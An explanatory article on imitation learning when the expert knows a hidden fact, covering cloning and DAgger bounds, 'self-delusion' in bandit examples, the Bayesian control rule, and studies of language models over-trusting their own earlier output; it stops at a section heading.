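# Can Imitation Learning Match the Expert in the Limit, and What Does Exploration Add?

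## The problem: copying an expert who knows more than you do

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of a skilled agent, called the expert. Engineers use it where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing down a score for it, as in driving or robotic grasping. Most of the theory assumes that the expert and the learner see the same things, but often they do not. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings of human drivers. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when it warns of ice, even where no ice is visible on the road. The car has cameras but no forecast, so it sees people driving fast on some stretches of road and slowly on others that look the same.

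A car that chooses its speed from the current camera picture alone can do no better than mix the two speeds at random. But after a few corners, the car also has evidence about the ice, because its wheels have either slipped or gripped. If it uses this evidence, it could in principle drive as the informed drivers did from then on.

Robotics laboratories often create this mismatch on purpose. They train a controller in simulation, where it has the exact position of every object, and then use it to teach a second controller that has only a camera. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the problem this causes for a robot that pulls objects out of a pile. Two situations that the teacher can tell apart can look identical to the student, even though they call for different actions.

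### The formal setting

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does there. After each action, the environment moves to a new state. An *episode* is one run of $T$ steps, from start to reset. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the task is going at each step. In imitation learning, the learner never sees the reward, and researchers use it only to judge the result. A *demonstration* is the record of one episode in which the expert acted.

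The *latent*, written $\theta$, is a fact about the task or the environment that the expert knows and the imitator does not observe. It stays fixed during an episode. Vuorio and colleagues model this as a family of environments, one for each value of $\theta$, with probabilities $P(\theta)$. At the start of each episode, $\theta$ is drawn from $P(\theta)$, and it then governs how actions change the state. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same model, but they call the latent a "context" and let the reward depend on it too.

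The expert follows a policy $\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s, \theta)$, which takes both the state and the latent as input. Such an expert is *fully informed*: it has $\theta$ from the first step and never needs to find it out. The imitator has to make do with a *history-based policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$, which chooses the next action from everything seen and done so far in the episode. For a given latent, the two produce episodes with these probabilities:

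$$P_{\text{exp}}(\tau \mid \theta) = P(s_1 \mid \theta)\prod_t \pi_{\text{exp}}(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$$

$$P_{\pi}(\tau \mid \theta) = P(s_1 \mid \theta)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta)$$

The two lines differ only in the action term. The expert's action depends directly on $\theta$, whereas $\theta$ can influence the imitator's action only through the states that came before it. Vuorio and colleagues define success as choosing actions that the expert, knowing $\theta$, would also have been likely to choose, measured on the imitator's own episodes.

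Requiring the latent to stay fixed is a real restriction. Earlier theoretical work found cases in which no imitator can succeed, because the expert's choices depend on something that leaves no trace in what the learner sees. Swamy and colleagues point out that if a hidden fact keeps changing and shows in the state for only one step, the learner cannot accumulate evidence about it. A fixed latent can leave evidence at many steps. If that evidence is enough to determine the latent, or at least the policy that depends on it, the problem has *identifiability*.

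### Cloning, DAgger and inverse reinforcement learning

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The learner fits a policy to recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's next action, usually by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. The learner needs no access to the environment and no further help from the expert. Behavioural cloning is the standard case of *off-policy* imitation, which trains only on situations the expert reached.

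*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner starts with a cloned policy and acts on it. The expert then labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This is *on-policy* imitation because the learner trains on states it reaches itself. It requires an expert who stays available to label new states.

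Inverse reinforcement learning infers the expert's goal, in the form of a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as learning "why" the expert acts in a certain way, whereas cloning learns "how". The expert isn't needed after the demonstrations, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the learner generally has to practise in the environment to train the policy.

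### Three different limits

Papers on this subject often show that an imitator matches the expert "in the limit". The phrase can refer to the growth of any of three quantities, and a guarantee about one may imply nothing about the others.

One limit takes the number of demonstrations, $n$, to infinity, which removes the error from having a small sample. This limit matters for most results on cloning. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone reveal the right history-based policy, but their theorem takes both the number and the length of the demonstrations to infinity, and requires the expert to try every action in every state repeatedly.

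Another is the amount of interaction during training, as in DAgger's guarantee. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the trained policies has an error on the states it reaches itself that is only slightly higher than the best available policy's error on the states visited in training. If no available policy can reproduce the expert, that best error stays above zero no matter how many rounds follow.

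The third is time within a single episode, and it is the one that a hidden latent brings in. Swamy and colleagues study the *imitation gap*, the difference in performance between expert and imitator, averaged over the steps of the episode:

$$\text{AIG}(\pi, T) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{exp}}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

They ask under what conditions this average goes to zero as $T$ grows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) also considers a single unfolding interaction, and states that a suitably built imitator converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. More training can't replace time spent in the interaction itself, because the car can't learn from past recordings whether there is ice today.

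Early mistakes also have no effect on the average in the limit. Rewards in Swamy and colleagues' setting lie between −1 and 1, so an imitator that makes mistakes for $k$ steps and then always matches the expert has an average gap of at most $2k/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows for any fixed $k$.

### The baseline with nothing hidden

Even when the expert and learner see the same state, imitation can suffer from *compounding errors*. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, lands in a state the expert never visited, has no recordings to follow there, and makes another mistake. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured on the expert's states, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is about $T\epsilon$, and after the first mistake the learner may incur the maximum loss on every remaining step.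 Its total loss can therefore exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, and Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the excess grows with the square of $T$.

DAgger's bound is $uT\epsilon$, which replaces one factor of $T$ in the cloning bound with $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured on the learner's own states. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of 100. If a wrong action never adds more than 5, DAgger's bound allows 0.5. *Recoverability* means that $u$ is small, so an early mistake can be corrected later with a bounded increase in cost. On a mountain road without a barrier, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound loses its advantage over the cloning bound.

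For years the usual conclusion was that cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the episode length, and that only an expert on call could bring this down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the difference came from the analysis and from the choice of training loss. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, $R$ the largest total reward possible in an episode, and $\Pi$ the finite set of policies the learner can choose from. For a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

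$$J(\pi_{\text{exp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The episode length $T$ does not appear explicitly, but if the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the dependence on length is linear.

The proof counts whole episodes, whereas the older one counted steps. The clone and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree anywhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no error. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most $R$. Minimizing the logarithmic loss amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of entire episodes, and standard statistical results give the rate at which such an estimate improves with $n$.

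Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Even in an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, no method can in general reduce the loss below the order of $T/n$, including methods that query the expert. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot, the clone's shortfall did not grow with episode length over episodes of 50 to 500 steps.

Cloning alone therefore suffices under two conditions. The learner's set of policies must contain the expert's, and the learner must use the same policy at every time step, or at least the set must not grow with $T$. If each step has a separate policy, the squared dependence on $T$ returns, and asking the expert helps again. A randomising expert is harder to copy than a deterministic one, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

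Later work has mostly examined what happens when one of the assumptions fails. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count each labelled state, whereas Foster and colleagues count whole episodes. They prove that a DAgger variant then has a better guarantee than cloning if mistakes are easy to repair and a label from a live expert does not cost too much more than a recorded one. On several of four simulated control tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning with half the labels.

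Imitation can fail more severely when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Every smooth, deterministic imitator still makes errors when it runs that exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in $T$. They propose using either a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, or demonstrations that cover more of the state space.

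The methods differ just as sharply when the expert is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must match the clean expert when a fraction $\eta$ of the demonstrated actions come from noise. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/T$, cloning needs exponentially many demonstrations in $T$. With 5% noise, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no noisy action. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, it needs only on the order of $T^2$ rounds, at least when it knows the noise distribution.

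The condition most relevant to a hidden latent is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this condition and find that errors again grow with episode length $T$. Any training objective that sums a loss over steps, including those of on-policy methods, can inflate the best achievable error by a factor of order $T$. Interaction can still help. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner who can question the expert needs to represent only how much future reward each action brings under the expert's policy, which can be far simpler than the policy itself. Recordings alone do not allow this in general.

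Rohatgi and colleagues list privileged information among the causes of such a mismatch, and the icy road is an example. At the first step, the history contains little or no information about $\theta$, so no history-based policy can equal $\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s, \theta)$ there, however large the network or however many recordings it is trained on. Foster and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply. The history-based policy can still come closer to the expert's as the episode goes on, provided that the learner draws the right conclusions from its history and does not, for instance, take its own fast driving as a sign that the road is dry.

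An imitator with a hidden latent can be judged on both whether it identifies the latent and how quickly. Vuorio and colleagues note that even the correct imitator may not identify the latent as fast as possible, because that may take active exploration. Foster and colleagues give a small example from training, in which visiting one state immediately reveals which of two policies the expert follows. The expert has no reason to go there, so neither cloning nor DAgger makes use of the state, but a learner that deliberately seeks it out identifies the expert's policy in a few episodes. Similarly, a driver who has heard the forecast has no reason to test the grip by tapping the brakes on an empty road, so the recordings won't show this test.

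## How an imitator mistakes its own actions for evidence

An imitator relies on a history of actions and their results. In the expert's recordings, the results carry information about the latent, and so do the actions, because the expert knew the latent and acted on it. Once the imitator takes over, only the results are informative. But a cloned policy has learned to treat actions as evidence, and it still does so when the actions are its own. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

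### The prize and the frog

The smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A learner watches many of these episodes, without knowing the arrangement in advance, and builds a statistical model of which choices and outcomes occur together.

This model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert picks box 1, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being there and predicts that the expert will find it, which is always correct.

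Then the learner has to pick a box itself. It has no evidence about where the prize is, so it follows the model and picks at random, say box 1. If it now updates the model in the same way as before, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. But its chance of finding the prize is still 1/2.

The expert's choice revealed where the prize was because the prize's location caused the choice. The learner's choice came from a coin flip. In the language of causal inference, the latent is a *confounder*, a common cause of the expert's action and its outcome. The learner avoids the error if it treats its own action as an *intervention*, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. This means a value that someone sets from outside, which has its normal effects but carries no information about its normal causes:

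$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues point out that the right update depends on the causal order. If a host always placed the prize in the box the learner had already picked, the learner would be right to be certain that the prize was there. The learner therefore needs to know what causes what, which it can't determine from correlations in the recordings alone.

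### The one factor that differs

The same distinction applies to longer episodes. Let $h_t$ stand for the history $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t$. By Bayes' rule, an observer who watches the expert should hold this belief about the latent:

$$p_{\text{cond}}(\theta \mid h_t) \propto P(\theta)\,P(s_1 \mid \theta)\prod_{i<t} \pi_{\text{exp}}(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)\,P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta)$$

An imitator that produced the actions itself should hold this one:

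$$p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t) \propto P(\theta)\,P(s_1 \mid \theta)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta)$$

They differ only in the factor $\pi_{\text{exp}}(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken the action if $\theta$ were the latent. Each belief then gives a policy, which averages the expert's behaviour over the possible latents:

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta p_{\text{cond}}(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s_t, \theta), \qquad \pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s_t, \theta)$$

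The first is the *conditional policy* and the second is the *interventional policy*. Researchers in control and reinforcement learning normally use the second belief without special effort, because they treat an action as an input that the controller supplies rather than as evidence.

The expert chose the actions in the recordings, so the conditional policy is the best possible predictor of the next action. Behavioural cloning trains for prediction and therefore converges to the conditional policy. Vuorio and colleagues confirmed this with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. They generated new expert episodes for every training update so that the network could not overfit a small dataset. The network closely matched the conditional policy on the expert's episodes. It also matched the conditional policy when it chose its own actions, but then it performed much worse than the expert.

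More demonstrations therefore don't solve the problem, since they bring the clone closer to the wrong policy. A larger network doesn't solve it either. This separates self-delusion from ordinary compounding errors, which shrink as the clone becomes more accurate on the expert's data.

### Five arms in numbers

A *bandit* is a set of slot-machine arms that pay out with different probabilities. Ortega and colleagues use one with five arms, and the latent $\theta$ is the number of the best arm. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The expert knows $\theta$ but pulls the best arm with probability only 0.6, and each other arm with 0.1. The imitator sees only the pulls and payouts.

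The imitator initially gives each arm a probability of 0.2 of being the best. If it pulls one and gets no reward, the conditional rule gives that arm a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 and each other arm a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The imitator's probability that the arm it pulled is the best therefore rises to 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015), or 0.33. Without the expert's action probabilities, the weights are 0.05 and 0.15, and the probability falls to 0.08.

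| Rule | Belief before the pull | After a failed pull | After a successful pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Interventional | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The conditional belief rises after a failure because the pull raises it more than the failure lowers it. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm that is best as one that isn't, while a failure is only three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so each failed pull doubles the conditional odds that the arm is best. Five failures in a row on the same arm would raise the conditional belief in it to 0.89 and lower the interventional belief to 0.001.

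This mistake shows up as *latching*, where the imitator keeps repeating an action it has already taken. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of twenty rounds for each rule. In one conditional run, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, although it paid out only five times. Of the other two conditional runs, one also settled on a wrong arm and one found the right arm. The interventional runs all tried several arms and ended mostly on the right one. These runs are better as an illustration than as a measurement, because they are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would suggest, and neither rule ever gives an arm a probability above 0.6.

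Engineers saw latching before they had this explanation for it. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of driving systems that repeat their previous steering, braking or acceleration. Repetition alone does not prove self-delusion, because a driver's consecutive actions are usually similar, and a clone may learn to copy the previous action even when nothing relevant is hidden from it.

### When a wrong belief sustains itself

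A single misleading update would do little harm if later payouts corrected it. The derivation below uses the bandit model, not experimental results, to determine whether they do.

Suppose the best arm is $\theta^*$, but the conditional imitator is almost certain that it is a wrong arm $w$. The imitator then acts as the expert would if $w$ were best, pulling $w$ with probability $p$ and $\theta^*$ with probability $q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the expert's probabilities of pulling the best arm and a particular wrong arm. We track the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the imitator's belief in $w$ to its belief in $\theta^*$.

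Each pull of $w$ adds $\ln(p/q)$ to the log-odds, because the imitator treats it as evidence that the expert favours $w$. Each pull of $\theta^*$ subtracts the same amount. Pulls of other arms change nothing, since the expert would make them equally often whether it favoured $w$ or $\theta^*$. The imitator's own actions therefore add $(p-q)\ln(p/q)$ per step on average.

The payouts work in the other direction. A pull of $w$ or of $\theta^*$ gives evidence about which of them is better, and lowers the log-odds by $D$ on average. If the best arm pays out with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the others with probability $\varepsilon$, then $D = (1-2\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. Pulls of the remaining arms give no evidence on this question. The average change in the log-odds per step is

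$$\text{drift} = (p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q} - (p+q)\,D.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $D$ is about 0.55. The actions contribute +0.90 and the payouts −0.38, for a total drift of +0.51, so the imitator's confidence in the wrong arm tends to grow even though the payouts are evidence against it. For the interventional imitator, the actions contribute nothing, so the drift is −0.38 and the wrong belief disappears.

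The same action term speeds up learning when the imitator happens to favour the right arm, because the log-odds of the right arm against a wrong one rise by 0.90 + 0.38 = 1.28 per step. A conditional imitator can therefore succeed, but it commits early, and its first few pulls and payouts largely decide whether it commits to the right arm.

Setting the drift to zero gives a simple condition. For $\varepsilon$ below one half, a wrong belief sustains itself when

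$$\varepsilon > \frac{q}{p+q}.$$

The left-hand side is how often a payout is misleading. The right-hand side is the expert's error rate on just these two arms, meaning the share of pulls that go to the worse one. So the imitator gets stuck when the feedback is less reliable than the expert. In the five-armed bandit, the feedback is misleading 25% of the time, and the expert's error rate is about 14% (one in seven).

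### Sharp transitions and noisy experts

Swamy and colleagues tested how the two rules respond to noise in a similar bandit with five arms. Their expert pulls a wrong arm with probability $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$, and the feedback on each pull is wrong with probability $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. They let the learners act for 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials, and checked whether each learner ended up choosing the right arm about as often as the expert.

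The interventional learner succeeded at every setting except $\epsilon_{\text{obs}} = 0.5$, where the feedback contains no information. The conditional learner succeeded at some settings and failed at nearby ones, with an abrupt boundary between them. In one failure that Swamy and colleagues examined, it picked an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it was right in only one episode out of five. They warn that this sensitivity to the setting makes the failure hard to predict or guard against.

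The drift formula may explain why the boundary is so abrupt. The outcome depends on whether the drift is positive or negative, and even a small drift adds up over 2,000 steps. A drift of 0.1 per step moves the log-odds by 200, whereas random variation in the bandit above would typically move them by about 60. A slight change in either kind of noise can reverse the drift's sign and therefore the final result.

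The conditional learner could tolerate more noise in the feedback as the expert became noisier (larger $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$), and the formula gives the same pattern. With five arms, the imitator of an expert who errs 20% of the time latches once the feedback is wrong more than about 6% of the time. For experts who err 40% and 60% of the time, the thresholds are about 14% and 27%. An erratic expert's actions are weak evidence about the latent, so the imitator is misled less when it mistakes its own actions for the expert's. It also copies the erratic behaviour and so keeps trying other arms, but it only matches a worse expert.

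Swamy and colleagues explain the effect by comparing whole episodes. The more random the expert, the more its episodes resemble those of a learner that starts out guessing. Earlier work had shown that cloning succeeds when no episode is much more likely under the learner than under the expert. Vuorio and colleagues also varied how random the expert and the environment were, and found that the conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert was the more random of the two.

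The formula's thresholds should not exactly match those in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, because the experiment added exploration noise to the learners. With probability $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$, a learner pulled a different arm from the one it had chosen. This weakens the link between a learner's beliefs and its actions. For the expert who errs 40% of the time, such noise would raise the threshold from about 14% to about 20%.

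The problem also appears in more complex tasks. In a simulated running task, Swamy and colleagues hid the target speed from the learner and showed it only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The cloned policy performed worse with its last five steps of history than with none. Vuorio and colleagues used a simulated moon lander in which the latent determines whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped. When the dynamics were somewhat random, a cloned network with memory did much worse than an otherwise identical network that was given the latent. The imitator needs history to infer the latent, but cloning teaches it to misuse that history.

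### When the error is negligible

The two beliefs agree when the expert's action probabilities are the same for every latent that is still plausible, because the extra factor then cancels out. They also agree if the imitator already knows the latent. Ortega and colleagues note that many real tasks come close to the second case, because a single detailed observation, such as a camera image, can show which task the imitator is facing.

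In between, the outcome depends on how much evidence comes from the environment compared with the expert's choices. Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst results when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy, or when the latent always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. The icy road is an example of the second, because on a long straight stretch a cloned car gets almost no evidence from its wheels to weigh against its own fast driving.

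In the extreme case, the expert is deterministic and never pulls a wrong arm. After one pull, the learner rules out every other arm, and no later payout can restore them. In the two-box problem, a learner that finds the frog has reached an outcome its model gave zero probability, so the conditional rule no longer defines a belief.

A model can also make this error when a user gives it a goal. Some models learn from recordings with many different outcomes, and users then ask them for actions that go with a good outcome, such as a high score. Ortega and colleagues argue that choosing the goal is itself an action. In the recordings, a high score is partly a sign that the task was easy. A user's request for a high score is not evidence of an easy task, but the model still assigns a higher probability to the task being easy.

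### Language models that read their own output

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time, and each one depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying that the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers.

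For Ortega and colleagues, the latent is whatever the writers of the training text knew that is unavailable to the model, such as their intentions or the facts in front of them. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If the model generates this sentence by chance and then takes it as input, ordinary next-word prediction treats it as the statement of someone who knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that this self-delusion will occur unless the model's training distinguishes its own words from those of others. They expect the effect to be small where the rest of the conversation already makes the latent clear. They also warn that if a model's output enters the data for its next training, the new model will only confirm the old one's biases.

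Researchers tested parts of this claim in 2025 and 2026. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or hidden and, in most cases, with advice supposedly from another model. On average, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

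The trials without advice are the most informative because the model received nothing new except its own earlier choice. When that choice was visible, the model never changed it, and its confidence was on average 0.21 higher than an ideal Bayesian reasoner's. When the choice was hidden, the difference was 0.001. In an easier task, the model usually corrected its answer after the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, so it was not simply copying.

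One result from Kumaran and colleagues does not fit the simple version of the theory. When they attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared: the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was not. So the model distinguishes its own words from those of others and gives its own more weight. An ideal reasoner would do the opposite, since only another model's answer could contain new information.

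The examples used to train assistants may explain this. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. The "blind spot", defined as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy with its own error to its accuracy with the user's error, averaged 64.5% over 14 open models without special training in reasoning. In common collections of training conversations, the typical example contained no words of self-correction. Further training on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Just adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

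When a model is trained on replies that never take anything back, its training data supports treating the start of a reply as correct. Such training is close to imitating a fully informed expert. But the 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

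Errors in a model's history can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Some very large models were nearly perfect with a correct history but got worse as the share of errors rose. In the bandit's terms, the hidden fact would be how reliable the transcript's author is, and the model treats the errors in its own record as evidence that the author makes mistakes.

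Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of a likely continuation, and their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history. The group also read records of failed runs by AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern. This estimate is rough because it is often unclear which step of a real task was the mistake.

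Some of this influence must come from a general tendency to continue patterns in the text, rather than from mistaking one's own words for evidence. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models incorrect draft solutions, most of them written by other models. On a set of hard competition problems, one wrong draft reduced the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 dropped only from 89% to 88%. Many models still did worse when told that the draft was wrong. Self-delusion cannot account for this, because the models had no reason to think that the draft came from someone who knew the answer.

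Agents that act over many rounds repeat themselves in a similar way. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces most failures in multi-turn conversations to the model's own previous responses, which the model tends to follow even when they are out of date. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Over eight simulated tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 with its full history to 68.9. The deletion also removed what the agent had observed about its surroundings, so an agent that used its history correctly should have gained nothing from the deletion.

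## When the imitator's policy converges to the expert's

Leaving the expert's action probabilities out of the belief removes self-delusion, but it doesn't guarantee that the imitator will come to act like the expert. Under the interventional policy, the imitator still has to learn about the latent from the results of its own actions, and it chooses those actions by averaging over experts, most of whom would be acting on a false hypothesis. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun present this policy as the *Bayesian control rule*, a way to control a system whose behaviour the designer doesn't fully know.

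### The Bayesian control rule

The designer starts with a set of $M$ hypotheses, one for each possible value of $\theta$. Each hypothesis comes with a model of the environment and a policy for an expert who knows that $\theta$ has that value. The rule averages the experts' policies, weighting each by the interventional belief $p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)$ in its hypothesis. After an action, only the resulting state changes the weights. (In a bandit, the payout counts as part of the next state.) The imitator can follow the rule by drawing a new hypothesis at each step, at random according to the weights, and acting as that hypothesis's expert would. This is *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling.

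Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive the rule from a single criterion. They look for the policy that deviates least from the right expert, averaged over the hypotheses. Their measure of deviation is the *relative entropy* $\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is how much worse $q$ predicts outcomes drawn from $p$ than $p$ itself does. For a given history, the part of this criterion that the choice of $\pi$ can affect is

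$$-\sum_a \Big[\sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s_t, \theta)\Big] \ln \pi(a \mid h_t).$$

This is smallest when $\pi$ equals the average in the brackets, so the best policy depends on which belief $p(\theta \mid h_t)$ the designer uses. It is the conditional policy if past actions count as observations, and the Bayesian control rule if they count as interventions.

### From policies to weights

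Let $\theta^*$ be the true latent. The imitator's policy is a weighted average of the hypotheses' expert policies, so it approaches the true expert's policy if the weights of all hypotheses whose experts act differently go to zero. Hypotheses whose experts act the same way as the true expert can keep their weight, so the imitator may match the expert without identifying $\theta^*$.

To find out when a weight vanishes, Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, compare each hypothesis $\theta$ with the true one. If the first state carries no information, then

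$$p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t) \le \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta^*)}\,e^{-d_t}, \qquad d_t = \sum_{i<t} \ln\frac{P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta^*)}{P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta)}.$$

They call the accumulated log-likelihood ratio $d_t$ the *divergence process* of $\theta$. It is the total evidence so far against $\theta$ and in favour of the truth. If it grows without limit, the weight of $\theta$ goes to zero.

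How fast it grows depends on what the imitator does. If the imitator chooses its action from a policy $\pi$, the expected increase in $d_t$ at that step is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a, \theta^*) \ln\frac{P(s' \mid s_t, a, \theta^*)}{P(s' \mid s_t, a, \theta)}.$$

The inner sum is a relative entropy, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ predict the same results for that action. So on average, no policy produces evidence against the truth. But if a policy only takes actions for which the two hypotheses make the same predictions, it produces no evidence that distinguishes them, however long the imitator follows it.

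Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an environment that has two regions, A and B. Hypotheses 1 and 2 make the same predictions in region A and different ones in region B, while hypothesis 3's predictions differ from both in each region. Hypothesis 1 is true. The expert for hypothesis 2 never leaves region A, so an imitator that copies this expert soon rules out hypothesis 3 but never finds any evidence against hypothesis 2. The expert for hypothesis 1 enters region B, but may take many steps to get there. To rule out hypothesis 2, the imitator has to keep trying the policy of the expert for hypothesis 1, each time for long enough to reach region B.

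### Boundedness keeps the truth in play

A run of misleading early results could push the weight of the true hypothesis towards zero. The imitator would then almost never act as the true expert would, and might never get the evidence from region B. Ortega and Braun rule this out with an assumption they call *boundedness*.

At each step, the imitator draws a hypothesis and follows its expert. The proof sorts the steps into $M$ groups by the hypothesis drawn and computes a subtotal of the evidence in each group. A divergence process is bounded if, for every $\delta > 0$, there is a constant $C$ such that, for any of the experts' policies and any set of time steps, the subtotal differs from its expected value by at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

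By Theorem 1, under this assumption the weight of the true hypothesis stays above a positive constant, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Every expected subtotal is at least zero, so every actual subtotal is at least $-C$, and $d_t$ is at least $-MC$. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, the true one's weight is then always at least $e^{-MC}$ times that of any other. At least one hypothesis has weight at least $1/M$, so the true one has weight at least $e^{-MC}/M$.

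### The core and the convergence theorem

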